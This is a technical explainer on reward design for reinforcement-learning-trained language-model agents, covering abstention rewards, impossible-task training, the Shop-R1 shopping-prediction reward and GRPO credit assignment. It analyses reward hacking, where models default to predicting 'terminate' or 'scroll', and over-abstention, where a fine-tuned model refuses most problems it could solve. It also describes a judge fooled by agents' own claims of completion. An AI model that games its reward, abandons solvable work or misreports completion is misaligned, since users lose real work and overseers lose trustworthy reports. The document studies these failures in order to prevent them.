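A shopping agent that hasn't found the right product could keep looking, but some tasks are impossible and some questions are beyond an agent's knowledge. In those cases, the designer has to choose a reward for giving up that doesn't teach the agent to give up all the time.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $w$ and abstaining earns $a$. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - (1-p)w$. Abstaining pays more when

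$$p < \frac{a + w}{1 + w}$$

If abstaining earns nothing, this is the $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ rule from the earlier comparison of payoffs, with $w$ as $\lambda$. A designer who wants the agent to abstain below a threshold $t$ can set the reward for abstaining to $a = t(1+w) - w$. With $w = 1$ and a threshold of 30%, that reward is −0.4, which is a smaller penalty than the one for a wrong answer.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three rewards for abstaining, with $w = 1$. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions using retrieved documents.

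| Payment for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rose with the reward for abstaining, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of correct ones, so about 13% of the lost answers were correct. That is below the predicted range, since an agent that followed the formula exactly would have given up answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, so 63% of the lost answers were correct, within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. The comparison is rough because it uses totals from three separate training runs, not answers to the same questions.

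Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure of truthfulness, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The reward for abstaining should reflect what an abstention is worth to the user.

The same rewards also have very different effects on weak and strong models. The table compares Wei and colleagues' results on their main benchmark with those of Gao and colleagues, who used the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on other questions.

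| Model | Correct before training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 49.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 48.8% | 24.0% |
| Llama without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama (Gao and colleagues) | 38.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 30.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen (Gao and colleagues) | 23.0% | 83.0% |

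Models with less initial knowledge abstained more by the end of training, with one small exception. The reward favors much of this abstention, because a weaker model falls below the 50% threshold on more questions. But a designer who reuses a reward that worked for a strong model may get a weak model that rarely answers.

Imitation can also teach an agent to give up too often. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 tries. The model then abstained on 91.3% of the problems in a school mathematics set that was unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. It had solved 83.0% of the set before fine-tuning. The model trained by reinforcement learning abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

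### Pay for giving up only when it is right

If the designer knows which tasks are impossible, the reward can depend on whether giving up was correct. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for problems that a user reveals piece by piece. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer if the user had given all the pieces, 1 for abstaining if the user had withheld some, and 0 otherwise. Training began with complete problems and split them into one more piece, up to five, each time the average reward passed 80% of its starting level.

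An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on problems given in pieces rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy on the same problems given whole. The model also correctly abstained on 73.4% of incomplete problems, up from 33.5%.

The result depends on how many training conversations are incomplete. Let this share be $m$, and suppose the agent cannot tell incomplete problems from complete ones. Always abstaining earns $m$ on average and always answering earns $(1-m)p$, so abstaining pays more when $p$ is below $m/(1-m)$. Li and colleagues varied $m$ for a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters:

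| Incomplete conversations | Break-even success rate | Accuracy kept in pieces | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 11% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 25% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 43% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 67% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Before training, this model solved 44.4% of mathematics problems and 15.0% of programming problems given in pieces, and it was trained on both kinds. Accuracy began to fall sharply as the break-even rate rose past this range. At a break-even rate of 50%, the model abstained from nearly everything, so its high rate of correct abstentions means little. The model's ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart should have delayed the collapse, but evidently did not prevent it. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems.

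Moving to longer conversations too soon did similar damage. When the model had to reach only 60% of its starting reward before the next piece was added, it kept 40.9% of its accuracy, compared with 71.9% at the usual 80% threshold.

### Agents that declare a task impossible

Agents that control a computer or phone through its screen often have the opposite fault. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) found that even agents good at feasible tasks often carry on blindly when the instruction contradicts itself or the screen. Training on impossible tasks can correct this, if the designer can make tasks that are certainly impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make them for agents that use software tools. The method collects several successful attempts at a task and removes the tools used in all of them.

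In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent training tasks for a desktop agent, including some impossible ones for which the correct response was "FAIL". In a test on three everyday applications, an agent trained with these tasks recognized 41.3% of impossible tasks, while one trained without them recognized 22.1%. Its success rate on feasible tasks was no lower, at 25.4% against 24.2%.

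Even so, the full training made the agent worse at recognizing impossible tasks. The larger benchmark has 369 tasks, 30 of them impossible. Success rose from 11.3% to 15.8% on the feasible tasks, but only from 17.7% to 20.2% overall. These figures imply that the agent correctly gave up on about 27 of the 30 impossible tasks before training and about 21 afterwards. The reward came from a second model, which judged from screenshots whether each task was done and sometimes approved failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that these errors made the agent overconfident.

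The judge made more of these mistakes when it could read the agent's own account of what it had done, and only 44.3% of the attempts it approved were real successes. Leaving out the account and requiring four separate judgments to agree raised this to 61.5%, and the trained agent's success rate rose from 24.0% to 27.2%. Designers should therefore not treat an agent's claim that it has finished as evidence when deciding whether to reward "complete".

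False claims that a task is impossible need a price as well. Suppose completing a feasible task and correctly declaring a task impossible both earn 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and wrongly declaring a task impossible loses $f$. Let $u$ be the probability that the task is impossible, and $p$ the agent's chance of success if it is feasible. Declaring it impossible is worth $u - (1-u)f$ and trying is worth $(1-u)p$, so the agent does better by giving up when

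$$u > \frac{p + f}{1 + p + f}$$

With no penalty, an agent that succeeds at 90% of feasible tasks should give up once the task is more than 47% likely to be impossible. An agent that succeeds at only 10% should give up above 9%, so it would abandon many tasks it still needs to practice. A penalty of 1 raises the weak agent's threshold to 52%.

The penalty also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt at a feasible task fails. If one of four attempts wrongly declares the task impossible and the other three try and fail, all four get a reward of 0 without the penalty, and the group has no effect on training. With the penalty, the rewards are {−1, 0, 0, 0}, so the false claim gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other three gets 0.58.

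## Reward the parts of an action and weight the hard ones

Penalizing false claims that a task is impossible makes an easy ending less attractive. A designer can also make harder actions more attractive by giving partial credit for each part of an action and a larger reward for the parts that are hard to get right. Shop-R1, the model of online shoppers mentioned earlier, uses both partial credit and larger rewards for hard parts. Zhang and colleagues designed its reward to prevent reward hacking, by which they mean the model repeatedly choosing "terminate" to collect an easy reward. Their results show less of this behavior in one of three models but don't show that the design prevents it.

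### Predict a shopper's next action

Shop-R1 does no shopping itself. It receives the record of a real customer's visit to a large online store and predicts what the customer did next, with a short reason. The record contains the customer's earlier actions and a simplified version of the code of each page. Zhang and colleagues sort the actions into three types:

- "click", where the model has to name the right button or link;
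- "type_and_submit", where it has to name a text field and write the text, such as a search query;
- "terminate", where the customer closed the browser without buying anything.

"Terminate" is the easy action to predict because it has no details to fill in. A click also requires the right element, out of what can be thousands on a page, and a search requires the right query, which can be almost anything.

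Each prediction is scored separately, so choosing "terminate" doesn't save the model any steps. The degenerate policy is to predict that customers leave when they actually keep shopping. This resembles early termination in an agent because the model defaults to the one action it can easily get right.

Zhang and colleagues trained their main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded actions, with reasons written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then ran 500 steps of GRPO. They used 176,949 training examples and 1,879 test examples from a collection of about 52,000 shopping sessions.

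### The reward schedule

The model receives some reward for a usable output, more for choosing the right type of action, and far more for getting the action's details right.

| Part of the prediction | Terminate | Click | Type and submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right type of action | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Details present | – | 0.2 for a name | 0.1 for a field name, 0.1 for text |
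| Details match the customer's | – | 1,000 × similarity of the name | 0.1 × similarity of the field name, plus 1,000 × similarity of the text |

The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Similarity counts only above a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues give 0.75 as an example. Without a threshold, the model could earn hundreds of points for a name that shares one common word with the right one.

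The factor of 1,000 is the difficulty scaling. With it, a correct termination earns 0.8 in total and an exactly correct click earns 1,001. When the customer clicked something, a model that predicts a click on the wrong button earns 1.0, because the third row only requires a name to be present. If it predicts a termination instead, it earns 0.5 for the format alone.

Training also adds a bonus, weighted at 0.005, for the model's confidence in the reason it gives, and a KL penalty weighted at 0.001. The bonus substitutes for checking the reasons, since nobody knows the customers' real ones.

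### Most of the gain came from terminations

The main measure is exact match, the share of predictions with both the right action type and the right details. Zhang and colleagues also report the share with the right type, whatever the details, and a type F1 score, which is low if the model misses some types of action.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Exact match | Right type | Type F1 |
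|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32% | 15.33% | 16.15% |
| Reinforcement learning with a binary reward | 1.01% | 6.17% | 9.92% |
| SFT | 16.76% | 22.25% | 24.52% |
| SFT, then a binary reward | 16.55% | 23.74% | 28.07% |
| SFT, then the full Shop-R1 reward | 27.72% | 36.40% | 31.28% |

The binary reward pays only for an exact match. After SFT, it left the exact-match rate almost unchanged, while the full reward raised it by 11 percentage points, or 65%. The improvement is very uneven across the three types of action:

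| Exact match by the customer's real action | Click | Type and submit | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.93% | 3.84% | 49.80% |
| SFT, then a binary reward | 8.12% | 3.25% | 45.51% |
| SFT, then the full reward | 7.39% | 7.53% | 81.84% |

The test set contains 690 clicks, 677 text entries and 512 terminations, so these percentages can be turned into counts. Of the full method's 521 exact matches, 51 were clicks, 51 were text entries and 419, or four fifths, were terminations. SFT alone made 315 exact matches, 255 of them terminations. Terminations account for 164 of the 206 matches that reinforcement learning added.

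The other 42 are a real improvement on the harder actions, where exact matches rose from 60 to 102 out of 1,367. The same calculation shows no such improvement for the smaller models.

| Model | Clicks and text entries, SFT | Clicks and text entries, full method | Terminations, SFT | Terminations, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60 | 102 | 255 | 419 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 84 | 80 | 120 | 373 |
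| 0.5 billion parameters | 74 | about 24 | 112 | 497 |

The smallest model matches the largest on the main measure, at 27.72%, although it gets hardly any clicks or text entries right. It predicts 97% of the real terminations correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it reached this score almost entirely by predicting "terminate" too often.

### A model that always terminates

A policy that always answers "terminate" provides a baseline for these figures. It would be right in 512 of the 1,879 test cases, an exact match rate of 27.2%. The full method made only nine more exact matches.

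A constant policy also does well on the type of action. Always predicting a click would get the type right 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the full method's 36.4%. The F1 score is better at exposing constant policies. For one type of action, it combines the precision $P$, the share of predictions of that type that are right, with the recall $R$, the share of real actions of that type that the model finds:

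$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program that always terminates has a precision of 0.272 and a recall of 1 for terminations, so its F1 is 0.428 for terminations and zero for the other two actions. The average weighted by each action's frequency is 0.272 × 0.428, or 11.7%. A program that always clicks scores 19.7%. The full method scores 31.3%, well above both, so it has learned something about when customers click, type and leave.

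Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time. The last row of the table adds the constant policy for comparison.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Exact match | Right type | Type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.72% | 36.40% | 31.28% |
| Without SFT | 4.63% | 36.56% | 21.92% |
| Without the format reward | 2.87% | 3.19% | 5.04% |
| Without the confidence bonus | 26.93% | 37.25% | 33.74% |
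| Without difficulty scaling | 27.83% | 27.20% | 11.70% |
| Binary action reward instead of levels | 27.04% | 27.46% | 12.11% |
| Always terminate | 27.25% | 27.25% | 11.67% |

The runs without scaling or without levels are almost indistinguishable from the program that always terminates. Exact match alone would not reveal this, since it stays near 27% in both. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from these rows that the model had come to choose "terminate" and rarely tried anything else.

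In the row without scaling, the exact match (27.83%) is higher than the type accuracy (27.20%), which is impossible because an exact match requires the right type. The project page repeats both figures. The exact match is more likely to be wrong, because the type accuracy and F1 fit a model that nearly always terminates, but confirming this would require the original predictions.

Although it trained on the full reward, the run without SFT went to a different extreme, with type accuracy and F1 close to those of a program that always clicks. Before training, this model never correctly predicted a termination in the test set. GRPO reinforces only actions that the model samples, so the easy habit that training strengthened may have depended on the starting model.

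The format reward was essential because an output in the wrong format can't be scored. Removing the confidence bonus lowered exact match by 0.8 points but improved both measures of type.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the latest page instead of the whole session, exact match fell to 14.74%, well below the score for always terminating, while the type F1 rose to 33.48%. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.7, which makes the model's choices more random. This increased exact match by 0.9 points to 28.63%, a larger change than the full method's 0.5-point lead over always terminating.

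### How much hacking did the design prevent?

The complete reward was better than either simplified version at keeping the largest model from always terminating. The model's type F1 was 31% with the complete reward and about 12% with the simplified versions, which is good evidence of this for these training runs. But the smallest model came close to always terminating under the complete reward, so the design doesn't prevent the behavior in general. Each configuration also has only one reported result, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

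Reward hacking is a doubtful name for this behavior, because always terminating earns little even without scaling. On the test set, it would earn an average of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.272 = 0.58 per prediction, while always predicting a click on some meaningless button would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.367 = 0.68. The run without scaling therefore didn't even learn the best constant policy under its own reward.

With scaling, the smallest model's 74 exact clicks and text entries after SFT were worth about 39 points per prediction, averaged over the whole test set. After reinforcement learning, it had roughly 24, worth about 13 points per prediction. These figures ignore partial matches above the similarity threshold, but they suggest that training lowered the average reward, which it was meant to increase. The explanation has to come from how GRPO uses the reward or from what the model was able to do.

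### What a factor of 1,000 does in GRPO

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, as the invariance proof showed. Difficulty scaling multiplies only part of the reward, so it can change the advantages, but not necessarily in the intended direction.

Suppose the customer clicked a button and the model makes eight attempts to predict this. One names the right button, four name wrong buttons and three predict a termination. All have a valid format. The published schedule gives these rewards and advantages, leaving out the small confidence bonus:

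| Attempt | Reward, factor 1 | Advantage | Reward, factor 1,000 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right click | 2.0 | 2.29 | 1,001 | 2.65 |
| Wrong click (four) | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.0 | −0.38 |
| Terminate (three) | 0.5 | −0.94 | 0.5 | −0.38 |

With a factor of 1, GRPO clearly discourages terminating and slightly encourages even the wrong clicks. With a factor of 1,000, the right click's reward is so far above the rest that the difference between a wrong click and a termination almost disappears, and GRPO discourages both equally. In this group, the scaling weakens the pressure against terminating by 60%, although it was meant to strengthen it.

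If no attempt clicks the right button, the factor has no effect. In a group of five wrong clicks and three terminations, each wrong click gets an advantage of 0.77 and each termination gets −1.29. Credit for the right action type is enough to discourage terminating in such a group.

The levels help because, under a binary reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which no response names the right button. After SFT, the largest model named the right button for about 5% of clicks. If its chance were the same on every page, two thirds of groups of eight would contain no exact match. When the customer did leave, the model was right half the time, so nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. A binary reward therefore often reinforces correct terminations but seldom discourages wrong ones.

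The run with a binary action reward kept the difficulty scaling and still ended up terminating nearly every time, which fits the calculation. Each page has only one right action, so the difficulty factor multiplies the only action reward available and mostly cancels. *Customer-R1* (2025) also trains with GRPO and gives exact matches a similar difficulty weight, which would also cancel if nothing else were rewarded.

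The run that kept the levels but dropped the scaling is harder to explain. By the calculation, it should have faced more pressure against terminating than the full method, yet it collapsed and the full method didn't.

Invalid outputs might account for part of this. SFT alone got the type right in only 22% of cases, less than the 33% expected from random guessing among three types, so many of its outputs may have been unusable. If four invalid outputs with a reward of 0 replace the four wrong clicks in the example, terminating gets an advantage of 0.10 with a factor of 1 and −0.38 with a factor of 1,000, so the scaling does discourage terminating in such a group. Terminating would also become the better constant policy once more than about 15% of click predictions had the wrong format.

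This effect occurs only when a group contains both a correct click and many invalid outputs, and the published results don't show how often that happened. The scaling itself doesn't explain the ablation result, which could also be a chance difference between two training runs.

### GRPO gives every page its own scale

Zhang and colleagues intended the large factor to make the model focus more on hard actions. For that to work, pages where the customer clicked would have to produce larger updates than pages where the customer left. GRPO removes most of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

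Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the update for rewards that can take only two values. Suppose $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed. The update moves the model away from the average failure and towards the average success, with a strength of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This is largest when successes and failures are equally common and zero when all attempts have the same result. Their proof uses rewards of 1 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same strength for any gap $d$ between the two rewards. Without the division, the strength is

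$$d \cdot \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

so the gap matters. The table applies both formulas to groups of eight under the Shop-R1 schedule, ignoring the small difference between wrong clicks and terminations in the second row.

| Customer's action | Successful attempts | Gap in reward | Strength with the division | Strength without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the store | 3 terminations | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
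| Clicked a button | 1 right click | about 1,000 | 0.33 | about 109 |

With the division, the click worth 1,000 points produces a weaker update than the termination worth 0.3, because only one attempt got the click right. Without the division, the click's update is about 1,600 times as strong as the termination's.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. Difficulty scaling would work as intended in this variant, but a factor of 1,000 would be far too large because the pages where customers left would have almost no effect on training.

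*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also makes a case for keeping the division. It shows that dividing adapts the update size to each prompt, and reports more stable training on synthetic tasks and school mathematics problems.

Comparing the two versions on Shop-R1 would be easy because Zhang and colleagues built it with verl, a library for training language models, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists a single setting that turns the division off. If difficulty scaling works by giving hard pages larger updates, it should help more with the division off than on.

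### Methods in which the size of a reward matters

Large rewards have a much greater effect on methods that learn a value function, because the network has to predict returns and its errors grow with them. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers.

Early systems for playing Atari games avoided the problem by clipping all rewards to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost could earn 1,600 points, but the agent received 1. Clipping made agents maximize how often they scored instead of how much, which sometimes changed their behavior. Clipping the total for each Shop-R1 prediction would reduce the reward for a correct click from 1,001 to 1, the same as for a wrong click.

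van Hasselt and colleagues instead keep a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values the network has to predict, and train it on

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is the original value. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the method, called PopArt, also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same. Without this adjustment, one unusually large reward would shift the predictions for every state.

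*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) shows how much reward scale can matter. On Catch, a very simple game, A2C, a method with a learned value function, scored about 0.99, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 reduced the score to 0.002, and adding PopArt restored it to 0.996. When the rewards were very small, scores stayed near zero even with PopArt.

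PopArt and GRPO both divide by a standard deviation, but PopArt uses one running scale for everything the network learns to predict. A reward of 1,000 for a click therefore stays much larger than a reward of 0.3 for a termination. GRPO calculates a new scale for each group, so rewards from different pages can no longer be compared.

### Normalize each reward separately

GRPO could keep the credit for the right type of action visible by normalizing it separately from the credit for details. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that when rewards are added together before normalization, the component that varies most can dominate the result. The factor of 1,000 does this in the example with eight attempts.

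Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then add the advantages. A final step rescales them across the whole training batch. In the group with one right click, four wrong clicks and three terminations, let one reward cover the type of action and the presence of a name, and let the other cover whether the name is right. Before the final step, the advantages are:

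| Attempt | For the type | For the name | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right click | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.42 |
| Wrong click | 0.77 | −0.38 | 0.40 |
| Terminate | −1.29 | −0.38 | −1.67 |

These numbers are the same whether the name is worth 1 or 1,000. Terminating is now clearly worse than clicking the wrong button, and the right click is better than both. A designer who still wants the name to count for more can multiply its advantage by a weight after the normalization. A weight of 1,000 there would bring the original problem back, so the weight should be much smaller. This is a calculation from the two published methods, and only a training run could show whether the change would stop Shop-R1 from terminating too often.

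Liu and colleagues also tested their method on the related task of calling software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, their method had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The format was correct in 80.7% of its outputs, compared with 76.3% for GRPO.

They also tried GRPO without the division. Accuracy was similar, at 29.3%, but no output had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Differences in format probably had too little effect once GRPO no longer enlarged them in groups where correctness was equal. Dropping the division can therefore make a small reward ineffective, which is a risk for Shop-R1's reward for the right type of action.

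Liu and colleagues also rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping their answers under 4,000 tokens. The models learned to limit length much more easily, earning nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy at first fell. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers improved accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 57.7% of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 53.1% when the length reward was unconditional. However, 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2% under the unconditional reward.

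Shop-R1 can't copy this solution directly. Brevity and correctness are properties of the same answer, so the reward for one can depend on the other. Clicking and terminating are alternative actions, so a correct termination has no click to use as a condition. Within a click, the 0.2 for providing a name could still depend on the name being right, but the model would then lose some of the partial credit that discourages terminating.

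### When the easy action is scrolling

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to OPeRA, a public collection of 692 shopping sessions by 51 people. *See, Think, Act* (Zhang, Gesi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same text-only results and adds versions of the model that take screenshots as input. The actions in OPeRA are text input, clicks and scrolling. Because the data don't record how the page changes during a scroll, consecutive scrolls count as one action with no direction. Scrolling is therefore the action without details, as terminating is in the larger data set, but it doesn't end the session.

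The test set has 107 text inputs, 856 clicks and 545 scrolls, so a program that always scrolls would score an exact match of 36.1%. The model has 3 billion parameters. The difficulty factor is 10,000.

| What the model sees | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, SFT and GRPO | Scrolls predicted, SFT | Scrolls predicted, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20.2% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 55.0% |
| Screenshot | 19.9% | 24.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |
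| Text and screenshot | 24.2% | 44.6% | 15.5% | 41.0% |

With text alone, exact match nearly doubled, but it ended only 2.3 points above the score for always predicting a scroll. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that their method generalizes, but extra scroll predictions could account for most of it. Reinforcement learning added about 275 exact matches and about 657 scroll predictions. If those extra predictions had been right only as often as scrolls occur in the data, they would have produced about 237 exact matches. More than half of the model's predictions were scrolls, although customers scrolled in only 36% of cases.

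The version with text and screenshots gives better evidence of skill. It beat the constant policy by 8.4 points, and it predicted scrolls at a rate closer to the true one. By the same rough estimate, its extra scrolls would account for less than half of its gain. The version with only screenshots scored well below always scrolling, even after reinforcement learning.

These experiments compare SFT with the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the difficulty factor. But they do show that a large reward has no effect if the rewarded action never appears in a group. None of the three versions predicted a text input after SFT, and none did after reinforcement learning, although the right text was worth up to 10,000 points.

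## Assign credit to the steps before the end

Shop-R1 can score every prediction separately because the recording shows what the customer did next. An agent that does its own shopping usually gets a single reward when the episode ends, so the training method has to assign credit for it to the earlier steps. GRPO gives every step in the episode the same advantage.

### Eight attempts at one purchase

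Suppose an agent attempts the same instruction eight times, and each time it searches and opens the same product, which earns a reward of 0.5 if bought. In three attempts, it buys that product immediately. In the other five, it goes back and turns to the second page of results. In one of those five, it opens the right product and buys it, earning a reward of 1 after six steps in all. In the other four, it opens wrong products until it reaches the 15-step limit, and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.348.

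| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three early purchases | 0.5 | +0.54 |
| One long success | 1 | +1.98 |
| Four timeouts | 0 | −0.90 |

The five long searches have an average advantage of −0.32, so GRPO makes the agent less likely to leave the first product, even though the best result came from leaving it. "Buy" appears in all four attempts that earned any reward and in none of the timeouts, and its average advantage is +0.90. A single network chooses the actions on every page, so reinforcing "Buy" can also make the agent more likely to buy on pages where it has found nothing suitable.

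The size of the effect depends on the implementation. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that divides the update for each attempt by the attempt's length. If all steps are equally long, a step in a 15-step timeout counts a fifth as much as a step in a three-step purchase. With this weighting, leaving the first product becomes roughly neutral, at +0.02, while buying still gets +0.22.

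GRPO correctly favors buying the first product under this reward, since buying it earned 0.5 and leaving it earned 0.2 on average. Buying remains the better choice for this agent until more than half of its longer searches succeed. Better credit assignment can help by teaching the agent which steps make a search succeed, but changing the reward is a more direct fix. If only the right purchase earned a reward, the early purchases would have an advantage of −0.38 and the long searches would average +0.23.

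### Learn a value for each turn

A *turn* is one complete output of the language model, such as a search query or a click. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette et al., 2024) gives each turn its own advantage by training a second network, the critic. The critic estimates the value of each state, $V(s)$, and of each action in it, $Q(s,a)$. It learns $Q$ by bootstrapping, with $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target, so information about the final reward moves back one turn at a time. The advantage of a turn is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and a policy-gradient method uses it to train the model's choice of tokens within the turn.

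In the example, an accurate critic without discounting would assign a value of 0.31 to the first product's page and 0.2 to the second page of results. Buying the first product has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.31 = +0.19, and leaving it has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.31 = −0.11. On the second page of results, opening the right product has an advantage of +0.8 and opening a wrong one has −0.2. As the agent learns to choose the right product there, the value of the second page rises. Once that value passes 0.5, leaving the first product has a positive advantage, even though the reward hasn't changed.

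Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on WebShop with the partial-credit reward. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5, prompted in several ways, and models trained with two other methods, but the paper shows this only in a graph.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to PPO. Their critic estimates a value at the start of each turn, and the advantage of turn $n$ is

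$$A_n = \delta_n + \gamma\lambda A_{n+1}, \qquad \delta_n = r_n + \gamma V(s_{n+1}) - V(s_n)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on later turns rather than on the critic's value for the next turn. They found that $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well. The table gives average WebShop rewards, where 1 is a perfect purchase.

| Model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
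|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, reasoning on | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The gains over GRPO are small where GRPO worked at all. Working by turn has the more general benefit of making discounting usable. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 15 turns away keeps 86% of its value, but a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps only 0.004%. Discounting by token would therefore make a distant success almost worthless compared with a quick purchase. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both settings fixed at 1.

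Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give evidence that the turn is a natural unit. In one search agent's training run, they examined a critic's values over 2,048 attempts. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in value within an attempt. Their method calculates an advantage $A_t$ for each turn and then adjusts it for token $i$:

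$$A_{t,i} = A_t + \beta\,(\ell_{t,i} - \bar{\ell}_t)$$

Here $\ell_{t,i}$ is an estimate made within the turn, $\bar{\ell}_t$ is its average over the turn, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The turn's average advantage stays at $A_t$. The paper reports consistent gains on search, tool-use and automation tasks with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, but includes no shopping task.

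All these methods depend on an accurate critic. If the critic overvalues the pages where an agent tends to buy, the advantages will be wrong too. Training the critic is also delicate. Li and colleagues needed a critic learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

### Compare actions taken from the same page

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which avoids a critic by looking for pages that several attempts have in common. It puts all actions taken from the same page into a group and compares the discounted returns that followed them. *State2State* (2026) gives the combined advantage as

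$$A(a) = A^E + \omega A^S(a)$$

where $A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, $A^S(a)$ is the advantage of the action within its page group, and $\omega$ is a weight.

In the example, all eight attempts visit the first product's page. Without discounting, $A^S$ on that page is the same as GRPO's advantage, so GiGPO also favors buying. Five attempts then choose a product on the second page of results, with returns of {1, 0, 0, 0, 0}. $A^S$ is +2.0 for opening the right product and −0.5 for opening a wrong one. GiGPO teaches the agent to choose better on the second page, but it still discourages the agent from going there until the searches succeed often enough.

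Discounting strengthens the preference for quick purchases. GiGPO commonly uses $\gamma = 0.95$, which reduces the value of a success ten steps away to 0.60. Under a partial-credit reward, the step term would then favor passing up a product worth 0.5 to search for ten more steps only if at least 84% of such searches succeeded. If only perfect purchases earn a reward, the hasty purchase earns nothing, so this problem disappears.

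GiGPO compares actions taken from the same page, but on long tasks, different attempts often don't reach the same pages. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* points out that many groups therefore contain a single action, with nothing to compare it to. Its method, ReBel, has the agent write down its beliefs about the task in a fixed list of true-or-false statements, and compares actions taken under the same beliefs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 75.1% of WebShop tasks, 7.7 percentage points more than GiGPO. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) deals with the same weakness by giving step-level credit less weight when few attempts support it.

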